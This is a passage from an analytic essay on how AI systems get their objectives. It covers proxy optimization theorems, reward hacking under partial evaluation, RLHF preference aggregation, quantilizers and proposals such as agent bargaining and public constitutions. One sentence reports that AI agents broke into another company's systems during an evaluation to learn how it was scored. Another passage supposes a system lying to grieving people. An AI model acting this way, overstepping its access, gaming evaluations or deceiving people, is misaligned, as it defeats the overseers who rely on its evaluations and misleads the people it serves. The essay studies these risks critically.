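A more radical proposal is to replace the people with language models given the profiles of imaginary citizens. Jang and colleagues tested this with six models. They first asked 640 simulated Koreans eight policy questions that real Koreans had answered in national surveys. With their main model, the simulated answers were off by 29 percentage points on average across demographic groups. Where one surveyed group favoured a policy more than another, the simulation got the direction right in only 49 of 110 comparisons. The simulated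 people were also too alike. Two of them with the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of answers nearly half the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent of the time for real people in the original surveys.

In five of the six models, the simulated groups ended with almost the same balance of opinion whether agents saw one another's remarks or only their own earlier ones. The debates had nonetheless looked convincing, as agents answered one another politely and between 35 and 50 per cent changed sides. With the main model, the final balance also depended little on whether the agents had started evenly split or all on one side, and it leaned towards the answer that most of the simulated citizens had given before any debate. Groups in which nobody changed sides scored about as well for the quality of their discussion as groups in which many did, which is a reason for caution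 in using such scores as evidence that people have listened.

Other researchers have found the same tendency. In a 2024 experiment by Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues, which both Jang's and Anthis's teams cite, agents assigned political positions drifted during debate towards the views the model already had. *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, a 2025 paper, describes agents that tended to agree with whichever statement they were discussing, whether it was that a boat was still the same boat or that it was a different one.

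Jang and colleagues also simulated the Korean reactor poll, giving their agents the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents. The real panel ended with 59.2 per cent in favour of finishing the reactors. After the simulated debate, a majority of agents were against it with all six language models. Simulating the valley's assembly this way would mainly show the language model's bias for or against dams.

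Simulated debates may still be useful for producing arguments. Over three rounds, the agents in Jang's main experiment nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. Nobody has yet tested whether real people would give the same reasons. A list of these reasons might include the cousin's point about the families leaving no trace in the valley, but a descendant would still have to read the list and recognise that point as her own worry.

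## What a powerful optimiser does to goods its objective omits

Suppose the official gives up on assemblies and hands the valley to an AI system whose objective includes electricity but not woodland. Let $a$ be the amount of electricity and $b$ the amount of woodland, in units such that $a + b = 10$. The true value of the valley is $\ln a + \ln b$, so each further unit of either good adds less than the one before. The valley starts with one unit of electricity and nine of woodland, and the system turns woodland into electricity.

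| Woodland converted | Electricity | Woodland left | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 8.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 8.999 | 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

A weak system that can convert only four units reaches the best possible result, even though its objective is wrong. A system that can convert eight units leaves the valley no better than before, and beyond eight the true value falls without limit as $b$ shrinks. The objective is the same in every row. An official who watched only the first four conversions would have had good reason to trust it.

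The size of the loss depends on how the two goods combine. If the true value were $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$, the even split would score 4.47 and converting everything would score 3.16, a real but limited loss. If the true value were $a + b$, leaving the wood out of the objective would lose no value.

### The theorem on omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this. They describe the world by $L$ attributes. True utility $U$ is continuous and rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(s) \leq 0$ are possible, where the cost $C$ also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The AI system maximises a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

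Their first result is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. The proof is that if any woodland were left, the system could clear a little more, use the freed resources for electricity and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled.

A state with some attributes at their floors need not be a bad one, and their main theorem says when it will be. Assume that for every level $u$, the set of states with

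$$C(s) \leq 0 \quad \text{and} \quad U(s) \geq u$$

is compact. Roughly, this means that anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually reaches a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. Then for any incomplete proxy and any $u$, however low, maximising the proxy eventually pushes true utility down to $u$ or below, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The result doesn't depend on how the system searches for improvements.

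Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer two remedies. If the system holds every omitted attribute constant, and the proxy values the others correctly, any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. Alternatively, the official can keep changing the objective so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. In the valley, she would switch the system to restoring woodland as soon as there was less of it than electricity. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with her reaction time. If it may waste resources, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

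The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem is both too weak and too strong. It predicts disaster only if the floors are low. If the system could not touch the last unit of woodland, the valley would never be worse than it was at the start. The theorem also excludes every utility function that limits how bad things can get, although proxies can plainly do harm in those cases too.

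Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, holds when some omitted good is above its floor now and every possible state in which it is at its floor is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy drives omitted goods to their floors, so under this condition it ends in something worse than doing nothing, even without infinite losses. Neth finds the condition plausible because the world is at least somewhat well-rounded. In the valley, though, it means that no possible gain in electricity could make up for losing the whole wood, which many townspeople would deny. Someone still has to argue for the wood before the result applies to it. The result also concerns only the long run, so it gives no date by which the harm will appear.

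### How much a safe objective would have to contain

One might hope to solve the problem by writing a longer objective. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, try to calculate how long it would have to be. They consider a very capable agent with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Let $p$ be the best average chance that such an agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome. Let $v$ be the level of true value below which they call the result catastrophic, and let $\varepsilon$ be a benchmark slightly above what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary objective. To stay at or above $v$, the objective must carry at least

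$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v \log_2 \frac{v}{\varepsilon} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

bits of information about what the designer wants.

If $v$ is 0.5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the bracket is about 2.3 bits. If the agent has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching any given outcome, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A modern computer can easily store that, but Marklund and colleagues think realistic cases would require millions or billions of terabytes.

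Their theorem assumes that an agent who learns the value of one outcome learns nothing about the value of any other. People don't learn about value this way. Someone who understands why it is wrong to flood one grave also knows something about flooding another. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that $p$ would still be tiny. But a broad group such as "the wood is still standing" is nearly always within reach, so $p$ would be close to 1 and the bound would almost disappear. The result is a serious warning about objectives that don't generalise, and how far it applies to real systems depends on how well their objectives generalise.

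A more encouraging theorem in the same paper fits the second row of the table. Under a mild condition, however little of what the designer wants an objective can cover, some such objective, optimised to some limited degree, improves on the starting point.

Objectives can also go wrong through error instead of omission. If a proxy equals the true goal plus an error, strong optimisation tends to select options with large errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the outcome depends on the frequency of extreme errors relative to extreme values of the goal. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimisation stops helping and then becomes harmful.

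### Teachers and test scores

Economists have studied the same problem in people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss proposals to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the tested skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics could be right to prefer a fixed wage, even when good measures of some of the work exist. The harder it is to measure one part of a job, the weaker the incentives should be for the other parts that compete with it for the worker's attention. They also recommend putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another.

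Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that AI researchers can learn from economists' work on contracts that leave things out. The comparison has a limit, because a fixed wage works for teachers only if they will teach reasonably well without a bonus. Whether an AI system has a similar disposition depends on how its developers trained it.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, build this into a model. A system divides a limited amount of effort between several dimensions of quality, and evaluators measure only some of them. If $w_i$ is the true importance of a dimension and $r_i$ is the reward for it, the system behaves as if its weight were

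$$\lambda r_i + (1 - \lambda) w_i$$

for a measured dimension, and $(1-\lambda)w_i$ for an unmeasured one. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, says how far the evaluation drives behaviour. Unmeasured dimensions then get too little effort, at least when effort is equally productive everywhere.

Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows without limit as systems get more tools, because tools can interact in pairs. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and evaluators can't check them all. But harm doesn't necessarily grow as the share of dimensions that evaluators measure falls. Suppose quality is the square root of effort, all dimensions matter equally, $\lambda$ is one half, and evaluators measure one dimension and reward it at its true importance. The system then loses about 5 per cent of the value it could have produced if there are two dimensions, but only about 0.5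 per cent if there are a hundred, because one measured dimension can draw only a limited amount of effort away from the other 99. Their model gives good reason to expect some neglect of whatever evaluators don't measure, but not to expect that neglect to grow without limit.

### Scores learned from comparisons

Developers of language models rarely write down an objective as crude as "maximise electricity". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and use the choices to fit a score $r$. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives the probability that a person prefers answer $x$ to answer $y$:

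$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)} + e^{r(y)}}.$$

If three people in four prefer $x$, its score is about 1.1 higher. The developers then train the model to produce high-scoring answers. The formula treats all the raters as noisy judges of a single quantity. The developers infer value from choices, as economists do when they infer welfare from what people buy.

In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that when raters judge by different considerations that the data don't record, the score ranks options by their Borda count, provided raters compare every pair equally often. The Borda count is an old voting rule that, in effect, ranks each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative.

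Suppose 100 raters compare three plans for the valley. Sixty care about cheap power and rank the high dam first, the low dam second and no dam last. Forty care about the graves and rank the low dam first, no dam second and the high dam last. The high dam wins 60 per cent of its comparisons. The low dam wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with the high dam and all of its comparisons with no dam, an average of 70 per cent, so it gets the highest score. The fitted formula predicts that about 58 per cent of people will prefer the low dam to the high one, although 60 per cent of the raters preferred the high one. If the developers had left "no dam" out of the comparisons, the high dam would have scored higher than the low one.

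The low dam may well be the better plan. But the score doesn't record that forty people were thinking about graves, or whether they found the high dam slightly worse or unbearable. The wood, which neither group considered, did not affect the score.

Human comparisons are still used in 2026, alongside other sources of reward. Marklund and colleagues write that rewards for coding systems may come from the number of tests a program passes, human comparisons, a written "constitution" of principles, or a mixture of these. Direct preference optimisation does not use a separate score but still trains on people's choices between answers. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) review 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and find that most never define values and use preferences instead. They also report that researchers are replacing human raters with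 language models, which removes people who might have noticed that something was missing. The papers they reviewed date from 2016 to 2024, so they are weak evidence of what companies do now.

Automatic scoring has its own dangers. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation seemed to have done so mainly to work out how the evaluation was scored.

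### Whether pluralism rules out a complete objective

All these results assume that a true utility function exists and that the designer has failed to write it down. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) denies that one exists. Spizzirri argues that no consistent utility function can completely represent human values, because a utility function puts all outcomes in a single order and Isaiah Berlin showed that human values are plural and often incommensurable.

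Plurality alone doesn't have this consequence. In the valley, electricity and woodland are two goods, and neither is an amount of the other, yet $\ln a + \ln b$ ranks every combination of them. Spizzirri also reads Berlin as saying that "there are no correct weights", but a complete function is compatible with that too, because it can rank every pair of states without a fixed rate of exchange between the goods. Here, a little woodland is worth an equal amount of electricity at the even split, and nine times that amount when only one unit of woodland is left.

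A gap in the ranking would rule out a utility function, and so would a strict priority of the kind that no function can represent. Berlin may have believed that some conflicts leave such gaps, but that is a further premise, and philosophers still disagree about whether apparent gaps are real or only vagueness. Spizzirri needs to argue for this premise but mostly relies on Berlin's standing.

If there are gaps, a designer can use a set of functions instead of one. Spizzirri replies that this only postpones the problem, because the system must eventually act, and must then apply hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person. But an arbitrary choice is sometimes acceptable, since the official may build either of two dam designs when neither is better. The objection is stronger when a system makes millions of such choices in the same direction, because the pattern then has the same effect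 as weights that nobody has defended.

Spizzirri's full argument combines pluralism with two other problems. Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to value, and an objective fixed in advance will fit badly in a world that the system goes on to change. Spizzirri thinks each problem undermines the usual remedies for the others, as long as nobody revises the objective. If pluralism doesn't rule out a complete objective, the combined argument is weaker, but the problem of a changing world remains because it doesn't depend on pluralism. One of Spizzirri's examples is a system that developers train to get people's consent. If users come to trust it because trusting users are easier to assist, they may approve things they would otherwise have refused. "Consent" then covers two things that nobody needed to tell apart when the developers wrote the rule. A hedonist who fixed a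 measure of pleasure in advance could have the same problem.

### What the technical responses protect

We can compare the proposed remedies by adding a third good to the valley, a rare moss that nobody has noticed. Electricity, woodland and moss share the land, and the true value is the sum of the logarithms of their amounts.

One proposal is to make the system uncertain about its objective. In an assistance game, the system starts with several hypotheses about what people want and learns from what they do and say. Even a little uncertainty helps a great deal. In the original valley without the moss, suppose the system assigns a 10 per cent probability to woodland counting as much as electricity and a 90 per cent probability to its counting for nothing. If it maximises expected value without asking anyone, it leaves about 0.9 units of woodland, and the true value is 2.11. If the first probability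 is 1 per cent, the true value is −0.02. If it is zero, the true value falls without limit as the woodland disappears.

Further evidence would not help a system that had never considered the moss, because a hypothesis missing from its list never gains probability. A designer could add the hypothesis that something important is missing, which would give the system reason to hold back and ask, but somebody would have to know about the moss to give a useful answer. Asking may also change the answer, as it can in a pricing survey, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that the technology people use shapes their preferences too. A system that could influence what people want might therefore satisfy them by making them care less about the wood.

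Designers can instead give the system several objectives, or one objective with constraints. In the two-good valley, requiring at least four units of woodland to remain gives a true value of 3.18, close to the best possible. This approach is simple and works for any good that someone has named and can measure. The moss does worse, because a system that may not clear more of the wood will use land elsewhere. Neth points out more generally that even a set of proxies can leave out something nobody can measure.

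Incomplete preferences offer a different kind of caution. The system could have a set of objective functions and change the valley only if the change is an improvement on all of them. If the functions give the wood different weights, the system will often leave it alone. The wood gets much less protection if the system may instead choose any option that isn't clearly worse than another. None of the functions includes the moss, so all of them would favour clearing it. The moss might survive by luck, because the system makes fewer changes overall.

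Limiting how hard the system optimises is the only one of these responses that can protect the moss without anybody naming it. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this in 2016, called a quantilizer. The system picks at random from, say, the best-scoring tenth of the actions that ordinary officials would take, rather than always taking the highest-scoring action. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as it is with ordinary officials, so no kind of harm does either. If ordinary officials destroy a rare moss in one decision out of 1,000, the quantilizer will do so in at most one out of 100.

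Developers already use looser limits. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often penalise a language model for moving far from the model they started with, or stop training early. But it is hard to stop at the right moment. In the table, the official should stop after four conversions, but her only measure is electricity, which is still rising. Neth considers an official who can at least sense whether things are getting better or worse, and warns that the effects of her actions may be delayed and that the changes she senses may have other causes.

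All such limits also prevent a powerful system from achieving some of what it could, since a cure for a disease may differ from ordinary behaviour as much as a catastrophe does. And they protect unnamed goods only as well as ordinary behaviour does. If officials in the region have flooded old woods for decades, a system that stays close to what they do will keep flooding them until somebody gives it a reason to stop.

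## Proposals for where an AI system's objectives should come from

Researchers disagree about where an AI system should get its objectives. Some would let personal AI agents bargain on behalf of their users. Others would record people's values in more detail than preferences allow, ask the public for principles, or hold every system to a few standards regardless of what the public prefers. The table compares these proposals, including how each would handle two awkward kinds of good.

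| Proposal | What goes in | Who settles conflicts | A good nobody will pay for | A good nobody has put into words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining by personal agents | What users would pay or accept, and sometimes their votes | The parties, starting from their legal rights | Lost, unless voters or the law protect it | May come up when users talk to their agents |
| Richer models of value | What people attend to in choices that matter to them, and why | Participants, by judging which value is wiser in a case | Can count | May come up in an interview |
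| Public input and fair principles | Statements that people write and vote on | The developer, in current practice | Can count if enough people agree | Missed until someone writes it down |
| A fixed floor | Tests of accuracy, honesty, lawfulness and competence | Whoever sets the floor, and users above it | Left to other methods | Left to other methods |

### Bargaining between personal agents

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people whose activities conflict could settle the matter themselves if bargaining were cheap. Suppose a sawmill's noise costs its neighbour £300 a year, and the mill could muffle the saw for £200 a year. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the mill pays for the muffler. If the mill has a right to make noise, the neighbour pays the mill between £200 and £300 to fit one. The saw is quiet either way, and the right determines only who pays. With a thousand neighbours,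 though, the transaction costs (the costs of finding everybody, agreeing terms and enforcing them) might be more than the deal would be worth.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier expects advanced AI to remove most of the obstacles to bargaining. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has an AI agent that learns their preferences through conversation and negotiates with other agents in a split second. A delivery truck's agent would find that the residents of one street charge more for diesel fumes because a child there has asthma, and would pay them or choose another route. If a neighbour in labour needed to get to hospital, the residents' agents would drop the price.

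This could reveal preferences that market prices don't reflect, such as how much people value clean air on one street at eight in the morning. Agents could also negotiate conditions. Someone whose ancestors are buried near a proposed dam might tell her agent that she would accept a lower dam that kept the burial ground dry, or a high one if her family could first move the remains with a ceremony. She could not express either offer in a survey that recorded only a sum of money.

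Coase's result fails in the valley, however low the cost of bargaining. With the figures that gave Kaldor's and Hicks's tests opposite answers, the dam goes ahead if the town has the right to build, but not if the descendants have the right to keep the graves. Krier accepts that starting rights affect the outcome, partly because people demand more for what they already have, and he leaves the choice of rights to existing law and democratic politics. He also leaves open whether agents should correct people's tendency to demand more. But an agent that reduced a descendant's demand from £50,000 to £2,000 would be treating her refusal to sell a grave as a mistake.

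To deter people from holding out for absurd prices, Krier would tax people on the prices they claim and make any coalition that vetoes a project repay other people's losses. Both rules would also hurt descendants who sincerely object to the dam, because neither distinguishes someone who is bluffing from someone who will not sell. At 5 per cent a year, a descendant who truthfully named £50,000 would owe £2,500 in the first year, which is more than she would pay to save the graves. If the 200 descendants vetoed the dam, they would owe the town its lost £6 million, or £30,000 each.

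Krier doesn't want money to decide everything, so he proposes a second mode, in which everyone gets an equal vote, for community values such as the character of a neighbourhood. Yet when he discusses an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood, he has the developer's agent look for the price at which every homeowner would agree. Somebody has to decide which questions belong in which mode, which is what Sagoff and the economists disagree about.

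### Unequal agents and misunderstood users

Krier expects good agents to become cheap, and suggests vouchers for people who can't afford them. Vouchers would not remove the income bias in willingness to pay, because even an excellent agent can't bid money that its user doesn't have. People might also not know that they had a worse agent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell belongings for them without consulting them. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

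In parallel versions of the market, Anthropic secretly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 and the weaker model's 4.06. These were volunteers trading things like ping-pong balls with colleagues, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other markets. But the people with weaker agents didn't know they were doing worse, and people who don't know that are unlikely to ask for a better one.

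An agent can also misunderstand its user. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) write in *The Coasean Singularity?* that this can happen because people can't fully state what they want or because the agent misreads what they do state. Selling a house is fairly easy to delegate, because most sellers care about the price and the time it takes. Buying one involves dozens of considerations, and small errors in describing them can grow. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that agents may not make markets more efficient, even if each person has good reason to use one.

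In *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, Rothschild replies that critics often compare agents with an all-knowing ideal. People's own wishes are often vague, and an agent may help them work out what they want. This is probably the best argument for using bargaining agents when people haven't yet put a good into words. Her cousin's remark led the descendant to recognise her worry that the flood would erase her family from the valley, and a well-chosen question from an agent might have done the same. But in a negotiation over money, the other side would see only a higher price or a new condition.

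People may not want to hand the decision to an AI. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with an AI that could suggest offers (the adviser), comment on their plans or act for them (the delegate). Only access to the delegate significantly raised a group's total gains, yet 44 per cent of participants preferred the adviser and 19 per cent the delegate. When people kept control, they often changed or ignored good suggestions. Each player had been told what every chip was worth, so a change that lost points was by definition a mistake. But nobody can look up what a grave is worth to a descendant, so if she overrules her agent, that may be the only sign that it had misunderstood her.

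A reader who commented on Krier's essay added that some transaction costs are useful signals. A man who gives up his evening to attend a planning meeting shows planning officials that he cares about the area. If his AI agent can object to every plan without any effort from him, the officials learn less from each objection.

### Goods that many people value a little

The wood has no agent, so under Krier's market mode it survives only if people will give something up for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) explains why they might not, even if nearly all of them care about it. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as the end of factory farming. Once it exists, everyone who wanted it has what they wanted, so nobody can be excluded from it.

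In the main example, a million people each own a distant galaxy, and each cares a thousand times more about a private project than about a shared good that everybody values. If they decide separately, they all spend everything on their private projects. If they all agree to fund the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as they could have bought alone, so each is a thousand times better off by their own standards. This assumes that twice as much of either good is worth twice as much to them.

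Making such an agreement is harder than it looks. Suppose saving the wood costs £100,000 and each of the 10,200 people would pay up to £50 for it. An organiser offers a contract under which everyone who signs pays £20, but only if at least 5,000 people sign. The shopkeeper thinks the contract is about as likely to succeed as to fail, and that her neighbours will decide independently. The chance that exactly 4,999 of them sign, making her signature decisive, is then at most about 0.8 per cent. On average, signing would gain her at most about 40p and cost her about £10. She would have to value the wood at more than £1,200 to justify signing. If the contract required all 10,200 signatures, every signature would be decisive, but a single refusal would void it.

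In Forethought's own models, such contracts also usually fail in populations of thousands or more unless the gains from agreement are enormous. This is a serious problem for Krier's proposal. Easier negotiation would help the shopkeeper find the other 10,199 people, but an agent loyal to her would still advise her to let them pay. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax people to fund goods they vote for, although a minority will then pay for things it doesn't value.

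Agreement might not help at all if people spend a fixed share of their income on good causes regardless of how much good each pound does, as many seem to do now. People can also agree to fund the wrong things. Forethought mentions "leaving large swathes of space as nature preserves" as a shared goal that would have zero value. The defender of the wood would object, but she couldn't rebut the claim by counting how many people would vote for the preserves.

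### Recording reasons as well as rankings

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that a preference ordering leaves out what people's values are about, and that a utility function doesn't allow for the possibility that some values are incommensurable. They proposed that AI systems should instead follow standards that suit their social role and that everyone with a stake would negotiate. A good solicitor, for example, doesn't simply do whatever the client prefers, because the role comes with duties to the court and to other people.

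In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend this to the institutions around AI. They use the term "full-stack alignment" to mean aligning AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time. For example, a person might join a social network because she wants meaningful connection. The platform records engagement, its managers count daily active users, and investors look at revenue. Each measure leaves out more of what she wanted, so an AI system that served the company perfectly could still fail to give her meaningful connection.

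One proposal is to use "thick" models of value, which are structured records that separate values from impulses, slogans and mere means to other ends. If a woman opposes a dam in the valley where her ancestors lived and are buried, a preference model would record that she ranks "no dam" above "dam". A thick model might record that when she thinks about the valley, she pays attention to whether later generations could tell that her family lived there. An AI system could use that record to assess a plan she had never seen, such as a low dam with a road across the burial ground.

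The most developed method is moral graph elicitation, which Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman introduced in 2024. A chatbot asks people how ChatGPT should respond in a hard case, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion. If someone answers with a slogan or a verdict, the chatbot asks what they would pay attention to in deciding what to say. People who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" ended up with considerations like whether the girl could talk to mentors she trusted. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. These judgements link the values into a graph, which an algorithm uses to pick the wisest values.

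Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans. Edelman and colleagues report that 89 per cent thought the process and the result fair, even if their own value didn't win, which is impressive for a question about abortion. This shows that participants accepted the procedure, but not that an AI system trained on the winning values would act on them in new cases. The people who ran the test had also invented the method. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

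The format could also distort what it records. The method treats values as criteria for choosing that are part of living well. A descendant who says that the living owe the dead an undisturbed grave is making a claim about a duty, not describing what she notices or what makes her own life go well. If the chatbot turns "we owe them this" into "I attend to signs of respect", it records something true about her but omits her claim. The same problem arises with the defender of the wood. Other thick models don't restrict values in this way, and Edelman and colleagues also discuss some based on reasons that people could justify to one another.

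Judging which of two values is wiser works best when one value corrects an omission in the other. If most townspeople sincerely think it wiser to care about heating bills, and the descendants think it wiser to care about the dead, the official gets from the graph just another count of opinions, in which 10,000 people outnumber 200.

### Asking the public

The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into their systems. In his view, people disagree too much, and even a correct theory would be an imposition on everyone who rejected it. He discussed three ways to find such principles: looking for values on which different traditions already agree, such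 as human rights; asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society; and combining people's views by a fair vote. Under any of these, an AI system could protect a wood only if people chose principles that covered it.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried the third approach in 2023 and called it Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution" for training a model. It shared about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic's staff had written, but put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias in a standard test than one trained on the company's version, and did about as well in mathematics and language.

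In 2024 Anthropic also added a principle about disability rights from this research to Claude's constitution. So members of the public can point out a consideration that a company's drafters have missed or underrated. But the researchers left out statements that divided the voters' two main opinion groups. They would probably have left out a statement about the graves if most of the town had disliked it. Edelman and colleagues also complain that the results included principles as vague as "The AI should be fun", which give a system very little guidance.

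The companies' current documents leave the final decision with the companies. Anthropic published a much longer constitution in January 2026, after asking outside experts for comments. It contains some absolute prohibitions and generally puts safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness. It also lists, in no particular order, many values for Claude to weigh, including privacy, creativity, the rule of law and the welfare of animals. This approach is close to what pluralists recommend, because it names several goods, gives them no fixed weights, and explains the reasons for much of what it requires. It also relies on the model to exercise the practical wisdom that Aristotle expected of people.

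OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, ranks the company's rules first, then instructions from businesses that use its models, then instructions from users. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers. They mostly agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't, but refused to allow political messages tailored to particular people, though some participants wanted them allowed. That decision may well have been right, but the company made it and the participants had no way to overrule it.

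### A fixed floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that majorities often want things that no AI system should encourage, which would make public consultation a poor way to set objectives. They think an AI system should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They would let people's differing values influence its tone, its assumptions about local customs, and its advice on the many trade-offs that don't breach these limits.

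Honesty has to be a limit rather than one more good to weigh, because a system that optimised only for results would learn to tell useful lies. Suppose an official's AI system predicted that the descendants would grieve less if it told them, falsely, that workers had moved the graves before the flood. A system that maximised their happiness would have a reason to lie. Kazeev and Phan's proposal forbids the lie, however much grief it would prevent. This protects the contact with reality that people value when they refuse Nozick's experience machine.

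Some of the evidence against majorities is weaker than it looks. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which roughly nine in ten people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that getting a job through personal connections was common. People who believe this may still hate the practice. The answers about bribery are stronger evidence, because fewer than half of the respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe was never justifiable.

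The floor may also exclude less than Kazeev and Phan want. They note that about 30 per cent of adults worldwide think children need physical punishment, and that parents may lawfully use it at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, so the lawfulness standard doesn't rule it out there. The competence standard might, given the evidence of harm, but they measure competence by the user's own goal, and a parent's goal may be obedience. They also want to rule out support for caste segregation, but someone can favour it without making a factual error or lying. To exclude it everywhere, they need a principle outside their four standards, such as that people deserve equal respect.

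It therefore matters that Kazeev and Phan chose the floor, though they say that AI developers already accept its parts in practice. They grant that any defence of it comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each standard is tested against something other than popularity: accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness against whether rules apply predictably. But tests of accuracy can't show that accuracy should come before kindness or loyalty, which is a value judgement that somebody has to make for everyone else.

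Kazeev and Phan say that the people who write benchmarks and run audits and safety institutes now largely set the floor. They propose publishing each version of it with the reasons behind it and letting affected communities challenge it. They are right that a fair vote can produce a bad rule, but Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", applies to a committee of benchmark writers as much as to an official with a dam project.

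Kazeev and Phan also defend the floor by arguing that almost any goal requires accurate information, honesty and predictable rules. They call this "an objectivity of means, not of ends", so on this defence the floor doesn't need to contain any intrinsic goods. They treat growth versus conservation as a legitimate trade-off above the floor, on which an AI system should present the range of reasonable views. A system that met all four standards could still help the official flood the valley if the flooding was legal and the system told the descendants the truth about it.
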